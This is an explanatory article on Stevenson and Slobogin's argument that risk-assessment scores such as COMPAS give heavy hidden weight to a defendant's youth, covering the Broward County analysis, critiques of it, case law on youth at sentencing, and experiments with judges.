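# Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin on how criminal risk scores count youth against a defendant

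## What are risk scores, and why does the law treat youth as a reason for leniency?

Courts in many parts of the United States consult risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime, when they set bail, sentence defendants or decide on parole. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) argued that these scores can count a defendant's youth against them without the judge knowing it. Judges often treat youth as a reason to blame a person less, but youth also raises the person's risk score. Age alone explains 57% of the variation in one widely used violence score. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may take them as a judgment of the defendant's character.

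When they wrote the article, Megan Stevenson taught law at George Mason University and Christopher Slobogin taught law at Vanderbilt. The Washington University Law Review published it as a commentary, and a version also appeared in the journal Behavioral Sciences and the Law. The article covers only adult criminal courts. By "youths," Stevenson and Slobogin mean people in their late teens and early twenties who are charged in those courts from the start, plus minors transferred from the juvenile system. They cite the law professor Barry Feld, who wrote in 2017 that states try more than 200,000 minors a year as adults. They set aside whether sentencing by age violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and focus on how youth can be a reason both to shorten and to lengthen the same sentence.

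### Checklists and COMPAS

A risk assessment tool is a formula or checklist that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Its designers typically search the records of past offenders for traits that went along with reoffending, and give each trait a weight. The simplest tools are checklists that add up points, so anyone with the scoring sheet can recalculate a score. On the federal post-conviction checklist, for example, three to six prior arrests add two points.

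COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is harder to check. It is a commercial set of risk and needs scales from a company called Equivant, formerly Northpointe, which first developed it in 1998 and has revised it several times. Staff fill it in from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The judge then sees a bar chart with three bars, each running from one to ten: one for the risk of misconduct before trial, one for reoffending of any kind (the general score) and one for violent reoffending (the violence score). Equivant keeps the formulas secret. For the violence score it has published only the list of inputs:

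- age at the time of the assessment
- age at first adjudication, meaning the first time a court ruled against the person
- a History of Violence scale
- a History of Noncompliance scale, which concerns past failures to obey court or supervision conditions
- a Vocational Educational scale, which concerns work and schooling

Two of the five are ages. The company has not published how much each input counts, or how it builds the three scales.

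Stevenson and Slobogin state that the tools they discuss are not products of artificial intelligence, although some later writers describe COMPAS as machine learning. COMPAS is a fixed formula, so the same answers give the same score until its developer, Equivant, issues a new version. This matters for any remedy because Equivant could explain a COMPAS score if it chose to, whereas even the developers of some machine-learning systems would struggle to explain a given output.

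Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk assessment tools, which they used to plan supervision and treatment, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Courts later began using the tools in sentencing. By 2016, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment, and several other states allowed them to. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Officials in Broward County, Florida, where Stevenson and Slobogin's data came from, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold before trial.

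Its accuracy is middling. A 2010 study for California's prison department found that the general score reached 0.70 on a common measure of predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally treat 0.70 as acceptable, and the violence score fell below that.

### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin case is the best-known challenge to a risk score at sentencing. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its measures. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

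The judge imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, a total of eleven, with six in confinement and five under supervision. Stevenson and Slobogin mistakenly write that the sentence was fifteen to twenty years and that the trial court added ten to fifteen of those because of risk. The maximum for the two charges together was seventeen and a half years, and the judge later explained that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

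Loomis made three arguments that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. One was that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report and dispute the resulting scores. This answer is weak, because a defendant can confirm every input without knowing how much each one contributed. For that information, the justices relied on Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, which describes the scores as based largely on criminal history. That description is hard to reconcile with Stevenson and Slobogin's findings about age, at least for the violence score.

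Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. A defence expert compared COMPAS to car insurers, which group drivers by risk. The court agreed that a sentence based on the score alone would raise a due process problem, but saw none where the judge weighed the score alongside other facts. Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. The two sides disagreed about how it does so, since neither had seen the formula. The court held that using gender makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

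So the court let the sentence stand but limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat it as the deciding factor on whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. A score can still contribute to a prison sentence, though, because a judge may weigh it when deciding whether community supervision would be safe, and a judge who decides it would not be safe has few options besides prison.

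The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written cautions that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders, that nobody had yet tested the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. The cautions do not mention age, although the justices quoted the Department of Corrections' explanation that an offender who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision, "will score medium or high" for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. They used this to illustrate the problem with group data and did not connect it to how courts treat youth.

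### Blame and prevention

Why a young person's high score should be a special problem depends on what punishment is for. One aim is retribution, which means giving offenders the punishment they deserve for a past offence, based on the harm done and their culpability, or how much blame they bear. Another is incapacitation, which means preventing crime by locking up the people likely to commit it, and here a risk score can help. The Wisconsin justices drew the same distinction when they cited scholars who hold that a forecast of reoffending has no place in a sentence based purely on blame for the past offence.

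Many American states punish people both because they deserve it and to prevent crime, and they also aim at deterrence and rehabilitation. Judges would have no use for the risk score if desert were the only aim, and no reason to care that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old if preventing crime were. Because states combine these aims, youth is what lawyers call a double-edged sword. It counts towards a lighter sentence, as a mitigating factor, because it lowers culpability, and towards a heavier one, as an aggravating factor, because it raises predicted risk.

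### The law on youth

Youth has stronger legal support as a reason for leniency than as a reason for harsher punishment. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the United States Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, forbids the death penalty for crimes committed before age eighteen. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) struck down mandatory life sentences without parole for the same group. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in *Miller* that juveniles have "diminished culpability and greater prospects for reform". The Court also reasoned that the threat of punishment deters juveniles less than adults, which weakens the deterrence argument for harsh sentences.

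Both rulings apply only to offenders under 18, but state legislatures have gone further. Florida, Georgia, New Jersey and other states have youthful-offender statutes, which provide gentler treatment for people in adult court below a set age, such as 21 or 25. Most death penalty statutes listed young adulthood as a mitigating factor well before *Roper*.

How judges treat youth in ordinary cases is less clear. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a 2009 review by Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn of about 60 studies of age and sentence length. Older offenders received shorter sentences in 57% of the studies and longer ones in 40%. The review casts doubt on the claim that courts reliably treat youth as a reason for leniency, but it does not prove that they sentence people more harshly for being young, because some of the 57% could reflect leniency towards the elderly.

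The written guidance for federal courts has changed twice since the article appeared. The sentencing guidelines give judges a recommended range, and until recently they also listed grounds for a "departure" from it. In 2018 section 5H1.1 allowed a departure for youth only where it was present "to an unusual degree". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 829*, in force from 1 November 2024, replaced this with text much more favourable to young defendants, which said that a lower sentence might be warranted because the defendant was young at the time of the offence. The Commission wrote that young people respond better to rehabilitation, and that they are more impulsive and more open to outside influence as their brains develop, which it said continues into the mid-twenties.

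The U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted that text on 1 November 2025, after exactly one year. It also removed nearly every other ground for departure, because judges had come to rely on their general power to sentence outside the range under a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a). The Commission intended the change to be "outcome neutral", and judges may still weigh youth as part of a defendant's history and characteristics. The Commission also planned to reprint the deleted passages in an appendix to the manual, with a note that their removal does not mean the reasoning behind them is no longer informative. A defence lawyer can still cite the 2024 text on youth, but only as background to an argument under the statute.

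State high courts have meanwhile extended constitutional limits on life without parole to young adults. In 2021, Washington's high court barred mandatory life without parole for people under 21. In January 2024, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court went further in *Commonwealth v. Mattis*, barring the sentence altogether for people who were 18 to 20 at the time of the crime. The vote was 4–3, as GBH's *Mass. high court bans life without parole for people under 21* (2024) reported, and Chief Justice Kimberly Budd based the decision partly on findings that the brains of "emerging adults" resemble those of juveniles.

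Michigan's high court ended mandatory life without parole for eighteen-year-olds in 2022 and extended the rule to people aged nineteen and twenty in *People v. Taylor* on 10 April 2025, according to The Gault Center's *People v. Taylor (Mich. 2025)*. The 5–2 decision made hundreds of prisoners eligible for new sentences, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan court bans mandatory life sentences for 19 and 20-year-olds* (2025). Jackson (2026), in *Michigan high court expands resentencing for youthful offenders, sets psychologist testimony rules*, reported that the court had also widened access to resentencing and set rules for when prosecutors may use psychological evidence.

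All three courts ruled on life without parole, and Massachusetts and Michigan did so under their own state constitutions. None of these decisions governs how a judge should treat a twenty-year-old who has pleaded guilty to a burglary. In a case like that, leniency for youth and the weight given to a risk score are mostly at the judge's discretion.

### The age-crime curve

Young people get higher risk scores because they offend more. Arrests climb steeply through the teens, peak around the end of adolescence and drop through the twenties. Criminologists call this pattern the age-crime curve, and the Sentencing Commission described it in 2024 as "one of the most consistent findings in criminology".

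The usual explanations for the peak are similar to those in the court rulings. Teenagers act on impulse, take more risks and follow their friends. They also have fewer of what Stevenson and Slobogin call "stakes in life", such as a job or a family that a conviction would endanger. Most people stop offending as their brains mature and they gain more of these stakes. Criminologists still argue over how much of the decline comes from growing up and how much from the jobs and marriages that tend to come at about the same time.

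So the traits that make young people less blameworthy are largely the ones that make them more likely to offend. The curve can be used to argue both for and against imprisoning young offenders. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledge the argument that a state that mainly wants to incapacitate offenders should confine young ones through their peak years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission cited the same curve in 2024 as a reason to consider a punishment other than prison, since criminal behaviour tends to decline with age. Much depends on the length of the sentence. Two years in prison at eighteen would cover a period of high risk, but most of a twenty-year term would fall in years when that risk would probably have dropped anyway.

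## How much of a COMPAS violence score comes from age?

Equivant keeps the COMPAS formula secret, so Stevenson and Slobogin had to estimate how much weight it gives to age. Using the public scores of several thousand defendants, they measured how closely a few known facts about each person tracked the score. This method, which they call partial reverse engineering, can show which kinds of people get high scores but cannot recover the formula.

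### The Broward County records

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 from the Broward County Sheriff's Office through a public records request. Its reporters matched the scores by name and date of birth to court, jail and prison records. Stevenson and Slobogin added public data on earlier prison terms in Florida. Like ProPublica, they dropped cases in which the score and the arrest were more than 30 days apart. This removed 723 cases and left 4,020 pretrial cases. The defendants were 18 to 83 years old, with an average age of just under 36 and an average of 2.4 prior arrests. Of these defendants, 79% were men, 48% were Black, 36% were white, and 40% faced felony charges.

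In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years, and found that COMPAS's predictions of violent reoffending were correct only 20% of the time. Stevenson and Slobogin instead tried to predict the score itself. Their result is therefore about how COMPAS rates people of different ages, and it doesn't show whether age deserves the weight it gets.

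This also limits the effect of a known flaw in the data. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reported an important problem in ProPublica's two-year follow-up files, which appear to be the source of the 4,020 cases. A mistake about who reoffended cannot change anyone's age or score, though it could affect which defendants are in the sample.

The county did not score everyone it arrested, either. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a 2010 study for the sheriff's office, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues noted that staff skipped people who refused the interview, had severe medical or mental health problems, or had bonds so low that they would probably be released soon.

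### Splitting up the variation

The measure behind all the figures is R². Suppose an analyst guesses that every defendant has the average score. The guesses will be wrong by varying amounts. If the analyst then uses some fact about each defendant to make better guesses, R² is the share of the squared error that disappears:

R² = 1 − (squared error using the fact ÷ squared error using the overall average)

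Stevenson and Slobogin used adjusted R², which subtracts a penalty for the number of variables because a model with enough variables will fit some chance patterns. In a sample this large, the penalty lowers the figure for age by less than one percentage point.

They tested seven factors:

- age
- current charge, including its degree
- juvenile arrests
- number of prior arrests
- prior imprisonment in Florida
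- gender
- race

Stevenson and Slobogin gave the model a separate yes-or-no variable for each year of age in the data, 63 in all. When age is the only factor in the model, the predicted score for a 23-year-old is the average score of the 23-year-olds. These predictions remove 57% of the squared error, so age's individual explanatory power is 57%. The results for other combinations of factors follow.

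| Factors in the model | Variation in the violence score explained |
| --- | --- |
| All seven | 72% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| Age alone | 57% |
| Current charge, juvenile arrests, prior arrests and prior imprisonment | about 20% |
| Gender and race | 10% |

Without age, the full model would explain about 24% of the variation in scores instead of 72%, so age's marginal explanatory power is 48 percentage points. Age alone explains 57%, so about 9 of its 57 points overlap with the other six factors. Some overlap is expected, since older people have had longer to collect arrests. The other six factors add 15 points to what age explains alone, and 28% of the variation remains unexplained.

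No other factor has a marginal power above 5 points. Prior arrests add 11 points to age alone in the table, but their marginal power is smaller because juvenile arrests, imprisonment and the current charge provide much of the same information.

The 57% figure applies only to the violence score. Age matters much less in the general score, where its individual power is 27% and its marginal power is 23%.

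A factor can explain variation in scores without being part of the formula. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) says the violence score leaves out the current offence because the company's research found that it did not help predict violence in general. Gender is not on the published list of inputs, and Blomberg and colleagues reported that Broward County did not calibrate scores separately for men and women. Any variation that these two factors explain must therefore come from their links with inputs such as a history of violence. Age is an input, but some of the 57% of variation it explains could also come from its links with other inputs.

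### What the 57% does not mean

Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) repeated a line from Stevenson and Slobogin that "roughly 60% of the risk score it produces is attributable to age". The 60% is the share of the variation in scores that age explains across the people in a particular sample. It doesn't mean that 60% of a given teenager's score comes from being a teenager, although the line is easy to read that way.

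Age explains a large share of the variation in Broward's scores because the defendants' ages vary widely. If the ages were half as spread out and nothing else changed, the share would fall from 57% to about 25%, assuming that the score falls with age in a straight line. It would also be much lower in a court that saw mostly defendants in their twenties. In a sample of only 25-year-olds, age would explain none of the variation, although the formula would be the same.

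Scores also differ a good deal among people of the same age. The standard deviation of the violence score, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, is 0.86 across the whole sample and about 0.56 among people of the same age. Those differences carry some information about risk. Blomberg and colleagues found that among defendants aged 18 to 23, 5.1% of those rated high for violence had a new arrest on a violent charge within three months, compared with 1.2% of those rated low.

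Another of the article's claims, that eighteen-year-olds have scores "twice as high" on average as forty-year-olds, is misleading because the ratio depends on a constant that Stevenson and Slobogin added to every score. The raw scores are nearly all negative, running from about −4.6 to just above zero, so they added five points to each to avoid confusing readers. Suppose the two averages were 4 and 2 after the addition. Had they added ten points instead, the averages would be 9 and 7, and the eighteen-year-olds would score 29% higher, with no change in the defendants or the formula. The claim also doesn't mean that eighteen-year-olds are twice as likely to commit a violent crime. The gap between the two ages, in points or standard deviations, is a sounder measure because adding a constant doesn't change it.

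### An objection from computer scientists

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried their own reconstruction of COMPAS and rejected Stevenson and Slobogin's. They objected that it used "only linear models", when the score does not fall with age in a straight line. They also argued that nobody can measure the weight of age from data that lack so many of the score's inputs.

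The complaint about linear models is mistaken. Stevenson and Slobogin's model is linear in that it adds up separate terms, but it has one for each year of age, so it can fit a curve of any shape. In their graph, average scores fall steeply between ages 18 and 30 and more gently afterwards. The model can't capture interactions, such as prior arrests counting for more in a young person than in an old one. Rudin and colleagues also assume there are no such interactions.

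They are right about the missing inputs. The violence score draws on up to 26 questionnaire items besides the two ages. Even after adding probation records to ProPublica's data, Rudin and colleagues could compute only 11 of them: eight of the nine on history of violence, three of the five on noncompliance, and none of the twelve on work and schooling. Stevenson and Slobogin did not add the probation records. If young defendants are more often out of work, a model that includes age but not employment will attribute some of the effect of unemployment to age. Age at first arrest is also missing from the seven factors, and omitting it has the same kind of effect. An eighteen-year-old's first arrest can't have come later than eighteen, so young defendants would tend to score higher even if the formula ignored current age.

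Stevenson and Slobogin had conceded much of this in the original article, writing that age's marginal power might have been lower if they could have controlled for employment. They replied that it makes little practical difference whether age raises the score directly or through things that go with being young, since young people get much higher scores either way.

That reply is good enough for a claim about young people as a group, but a judge can't use it to explain why one defendant scored high. Two nineteen-year-olds might both score above average, one with a job and no earlier arrests, the other unemployed, first arrested at thirteen and with several probation violations. Youth may be nearly the whole reason the first scored above average but a much smaller part of the reason the second did, and neither the 57% nor the 48% figure shows that difference.

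### A second estimate

Rudin and colleagues tried to work around the missing inputs by looking only at the lowest scores. The published description presents the violence score as a sum of terms, and a bad record or a lack of work can only raise it. So the lowest score at any age should belong to someone with no record, no problems with work or schooling, and a first arrest at their current age. If the data include such a person at most ages, the bottom edge of a graph of scores against age will show how age itself affects the score, whatever everyone else's missing answers are.

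They used 92 defendants to fit a line with three bends to that edge. The line falls by about 0.205 points a year until nearly age 22, 0.070 until the mid-thirties, 0.040 until about 48, and 0.026 after that. By this estimate, the age term is about −1.88 at eighteen and −3.75 at forty, a gap of about 2.2 standard deviations of the score. On a bell curve, that would separate a person at the 14th percentile from one at the 86th. More than two fifths of the drop comes between eighteen and twenty-two, and those four years lower the score by more than the twenty years from forty to sixty.

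So a method designed to avoid the missing-data problem also finds a very large effect of age, though it isn't fully independent evidence because it uses the same county's records. Rudin and colleagues had no answers on work and schooling, so they could not check that the lowest-scoring eighteen-year-olds had the best possible answers. If hardly any eighteen-year-old can get the lowest score on the work and schooling scale, because few have finished school and found steady work, then part of the gap at the bottom edge comes from schooling and jobs rather than age. The edge may also combine the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because the people who define it were first arrested at their current age. Rudin and colleagues say that only the company could verify their curve.

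Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the violence score and found only a weak link between the remainder and criminal history. They tried several machine-learning methods that can pick up complicated patterns, and the typical error stayed between 0.45 and 0.47 points, about the same as in Stevenson and Slobogin's seven-factor model. Since more flexible methods did not help much, the unexplained part probably comes from missing or faulty data rather than from the form of the model. The weak link to criminal history could have the same cause, because Rudin and colleagues were unsure that they had counted past offences the way the sheriff's staff did.

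How a study adjusts for age also affects the better-known dispute over race. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants got higher scores even after it adjusted for age and criminal history, but it sorted ages into three broad bands. Scores fall steeply in the early twenties, so bands that wide leave large age differences within each group, and some of the effect of age can then look like an effect of race. After subtracting their age curve, Rudin and colleagues found that adding race barely improved the predictions. They concluded that the score depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

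### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe's guide gives the violence score as an equation that multiplies each of the two ages by a negative weight and each of the three scales by a positive one. Taken literally, the equation means that each extra year lowers the score by the same amount, which the Broward data contradict. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quoted Northpointe's response in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The company called the equation "a clearly informal description" and said that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the scope of a guide for practitioners, but it did not publish the transformations. Its response suggests that the formula transforms age nonlinearly before weighting it, as Rudin and colleagues had guessed.

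Northpointe also pointed out that when Rudin and colleagues compared models with and without age, they left age at first arrest in both. The criticism is fair because age at first arrest could stand in for age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none. Northpointe added that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that the people being scored do not have this access.

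Northpointe tells staff in its guide that age "carries a lot of weight" in the violence score. It gives the example of a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, whose history of violence puts him in the top tenth of offenders. His arrests include assault, domestic violence and a weapons offence, yet his violence score is 3 out of 10. The company writes that if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8, which counts as high.

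In this hypothetical example, changing the man's two ages moves him from low risk to high, even though his violent record stays the same. Because both ages change at once, the example can't show how much each contributes. But it comes from the company that holds the formula, and it doesn't depend on guesses about missing data.

### Age in other tools

Stevenson and Slobogin also looked at tools with public scoring sheets. For each tool, they calculated how many more points an eighteen-year-old gets than an otherwise similar fifty-year-old, and compared that difference with the points for one kind of criminal record.

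| Tool | Points for being 18 | Points for criminal record | Record in question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) | 2 | 2 | three to six prior arrests |
| Federal pretrial tool | 2 | 2 | five or more felony convictions |
| Public Safety Assessment (pretrial) | 2 | 2 | three or more violent convictions |
| Static-99 (men convicted of sex offences) | 2 | 1 | any prior violent, non-sexual conviction |
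| Virginia, fraud and larceny | 21 | 15 | three or more adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, drugs | 8 | 5 | three adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, sex offences | 12 | 8 | two or more felony arrests and up to three misdemeanour arrests |

In every row, being eighteen counts for at least as much as the criminal record beside it. At least one tool gives being eighteen the same weight as three violent convictions. In Virginia, being eighteen counts for three to six points more than the record (the article's text gives four to six).

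The table is weaker evidence than the COMPAS analysis. Each row compares age with only one kind of record, and a defendant with a long history may get points on several items at once. The table also compares points on a scoring sheet rather than variation among real defendants, so it cannot show that age dominates these scores as it dominates the COMPAS violence score.

Only some of these tools are relevant to sentencing, and two are for decisions before trial. Stevenson and Slobogin describe the PCRA as the federal sentencing tool, but according to a research summary from Palo Alto University, federal courts do not use risk assessment to inform sentences, and the PCRA guides later decisions meant to reduce a person's risk. The Virginia worksheets are the clearest examples of sentencing tools that give heavy weight to youth.

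Some other risk tools do not use age. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised omits it, although it includes employment and other factors correlated with age. The community supervision tools that courts in Ohio and Indiana use in sentencing also omit it. Both states include age in their tools for prison placement and release, but give it relatively little weight.

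## Why would a hidden weight on youth be unjust?

A heavy weight on age is not unjust in itself, since young people do reoffend more often. But a judge who is also deciding how much blame a defendant deserves, and does not know how much of the score comes from age, may blame the defendant more for being young. Stevenson and Slobogin hold that youth can never make a person more to blame, because everyone passes through it and nobody controls it. They accept that it lowers blame, and leave open whether a judge may also count it as a risk.

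### Youth as a sign of danger

Where a state punishes people both because they deserve it and to prevent crime, Stevenson and Slobogin think a judge could count youth both for and against a defendant. They imagine a young offender who wanted to please others, which makes him less to blame but more likely to offend again. A judge might shorten his sentence after deciding that the risk is small and that treatment outside prison can deal with it. But a judge might decide that a very impulsive youth is dangerous and reasons too well to deserve leniency.

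Two Supreme Court rulings on the death penalty, together with the rulings on juveniles, suggest that judges should never count youth against a defendant, though Stevenson and Slobogin call the question unresolved. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, partly because it feared that juries would take the disability as a sign of future danger. It called this a "two-edged sword". In *Zant v. Stephens* (1983), it noted with approval that Georgia's death penalty law did not label as aggravating anything that should favour a lighter penalty, "such as perhaps the defendant's mental illness".

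The main authority on the other side is *Johnson v. Texas*, a 1993 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Dorsie Johnson was 19 when he killed a shop clerk. Texas law made his sentence depend partly on whether the jury thought he would probably commit more violent crimes. The jury thought so, and he was sentenced to death. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that jurors could count Johnson's youth in his favour, because young people grow out of recklessness, and that the sentence would still be constitutional if a juror counted his youth against him.

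Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, thought it reasonably likely that the jurors had done that, because the danger from his youth would last for some time. In October 1992, a lawyer for Gary Graham, who was 17 at the time of his crime, had made a similar point to the U.S. Supreme Court, calling youth "double-edged" because a 17-year-old has longer to go before outgrowing bad behaviour.

The New Jersey Supreme Court has since held unanimously, in *State v. Cynthia Rivera* (2021), that youth can count only in a defendant's favour. Rivera was 18 when she helped to plan a robbery in which one man died. She had no criminal record, but the trial judge gave great weight to the risk that she would reoffend, reasoning that she "hasn't had enough time" to build up a criminal history. The Supreme Court threw out her fifteen-year sentence. Its reasoning was narrower than its rule, because the justices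 objected that the trial judge had guessed at crimes Rivera might have gone on to commit, and they did not discuss risk scores. Still, a New Jersey judge would find it hard to reconcile that rule with relying on a score that was high mainly because of age.

Ordinary sentencing practice is divided too. The studies that Wu and Spohn (2009) reviewed in *Does an Offender's Age Have an Effect on Sentence Length?* had mixed results on whether younger or older offenders get longer sentences. Federal courts were more likely than state courts to treat youth as mitigating, and northern courts were more likely than southern ones to treat it as aggravating. These differences were smaller in studies that controlled better for other facts, so some of them may reflect the cases rather than the judges. A count of studies also doesn't show how large the differences in sentences were. According to *Race and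 Gender Differences in the Age-Sentencing Relationship* (2025), a study of Pennsylvania courts, sentencing researchers always control for age but have done relatively little in-depth work on its effect.

### From a risk score to blame

Stevenson and Slobogin argue that a reason for leniency cannot also raise blame, and they rely on *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977), a death penalty case about mental illness. The trial court accepted that Huckaby's serious mental illness made him less blameworthy. It sentenced him to death anyway, partly because of the gruesome way he committed the crime, which Florida law treats as especially blameworthy. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness resulted directly from the illness. The trial court had therefore used the illness both to reduce his blame and, through its effects, to increase it.

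Stevenson and Slobogin fear that a judge could make the same mistake with a risk score without noticing. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Age accounts for much of the difference between people's risk scores.
2. The judge does not know how much.
3. The judge takes "high risk" as a statement about the defendant's character.
4. The judge thinks that people of bad character deserve more blame.
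5. So a young defendant gets more blame for being young.

Stevenson and Slobogin illustrate the problem with two invented defendants. James is 18 and is charged with marijuana possession. He has another marijuana charge pending and once failed to appear in court. Carl is 40 and is charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. Stevenson and Slobogin write that it is "very possible" that both men would get the same COMPAS violence score, James largely because of his age and Carl largely because of his record. A judge who sees the same label on both might think equally badly of them.

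The example assumes the equal scores rather than calculating them, and it leaves out when each man was first arrested and whether he has a job, both of which affect the score. Northpointe's example of a 51-year-old with a long violent record and a score of 3 suggests that Carl might score lower than James. A judge sentencing James would also see his file, which has two marijuana charges and no violence, and the label would have to outweigh that file. The mistake seems more likely with a 19-year-old charged with robbery, whose file already gives the judge some reason to think badly of him.

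The Broward County data support the premise about age for the violence score, at least across defendants as a group. The premise about what judges know needs qualifying, because a judge always knows the defendant's age, and many judges surely know that young people offend more. But they probably don't know how many points youth adds to the score. In a survey that Stevenson and Slobogin cite, only 29% of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with the state's risk assessment tool. Even without thinking about character, a judge who underestimates the weight of age can count youth twice, once through the score and again through a personal hunch that 19-year-olds are dangerous.

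Stevenson and Slobogin have less support for the step from risk to character. They quote *Deck v. Missouri* (2005), in which the Supreme Court wrote that evidence of danger "almost inevitably affects adversely the jury's perception of the character of the defendant". But the Court was writing about jurors who had seen a defendant in shackles, which is very different from a judge seeing a bar chart in a file. They also cite state rulings that mention danger and character together, such as an Indiana case about an offender's "predatory, disturbing, dangerous" character. Those rulings show that judges connect the two ideas, but not that a risk score leads them to make the connection. *Johnson v. Texas* is better support, because Kennedy wrote there that the question of future danger is "not independent of an assessment of personal culpability".

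Stevenson and Slobogin cite legal theorists such as Peter Arenella to link character with blame. Arenella argued that courts can judge accused people only by assessing their character. Other theorists hold that people deserve punishment only for what they did. Stevenson and Slobogin's argument doesn't depend on which view is right, because it requires only that judges believe character and blame are linked.

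### Experiments with judges

In *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, Jonnson and Viljoen (2020) tested whether a risk rating changes what judges think of a defendant. The judges, nearly all American, read about Steve, an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to theft. One group read a description with many risk factors, including a history of violence, truancy and precarious housing, and the other read one with few. Some judges in each group also read that a well-supported tool had rated Steve's risk, as high in the first group and low in the second. The judges then rated statements about him from 0 to 5.

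The rating made no significant difference to the judges' opinion of Steve, but the description did. When judges rated whether he deserved a harsher penalty than other juveniles who had committed similar crimes, the average was 2.00 with the high-risk description and 0.86 with the low-risk one. On whether he would probably be a lifelong criminal, the averages were 2.47 and 0.53. So judges let facts that predict crime affect their view of what he deserved, although some of those facts, such as a history of violence, are arguably relevant to blame anyway.

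This is evidence against the idea that the label itself causes the harm, but only where the label matches the rest of the file. James has a high score and little besides his age to explain it, and none of the judges read about anyone like him. The experiment was also small, with 139 judges, only 28 of whom saw the high-risk description together with a rating. Fewer than one in ten invited judges responded. Jonnson and Viljoen acknowledge they could have missed small effects.

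The rating may still have affected judges' recommendations. Given the high-risk description, 96% of judges recommended an intensive programme when they saw a rating, compared with 79% when they did not. However, the test of whether the rating's effect depended on the description fell just short of statistical significance. The rating made little difference to whether judges recommended a restrictive placement, such as custody.

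A larger experiment, on poverty, comes closer to what Stevenson and Slobogin feared. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave 340 judges a drug case to sentence. They varied only whether the defendant was poor or fairly affluent and whether the file included risk information. A research summary, Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, gives the probability that judges chose jail or prison:

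| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The risk information was identical for both defendants. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan think judges treated poverty as a partial excuse until the risk information made them think about future crime, and then treated poverty as a sign of danger. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because they measured sentences and not opinions about blame.

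If this is right, a risk score can turn a reason for leniency into a reason for prison without making the judge think worse of the defendant's character. This can happen even when nothing is hidden, since the judges in the study knew who was poor. The researchers deliberately chose a borderline case and warned that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms. They also did not vary the defendant's age.

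Another experiment, by the law professor Sonja Starr, compared two defendants who had committed the same crime. According to *Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review, participants tended to punish the one with the higher predicted risk more harshly, even though the facts suggested he was less to blame. This too could happen if people care more about danger than about blame.

### Decisions about risk alone

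The argument is weaker when a judge sets bail. The judge has to decide whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime. The defendant has not been convicted yet, so blame should not matter. If James and Carl pose the same risk, a judge who treats them alike is consistent. Stevenson and Slobogin write that the conflict disappears where risk is the only issue, but they also list pretrial detention among the decisions that a hidden weight on youth could distort. Broward County used COMPAS mainly before trial, so the 57% figure is based on scores from the kind of decision where their argument is weakest.

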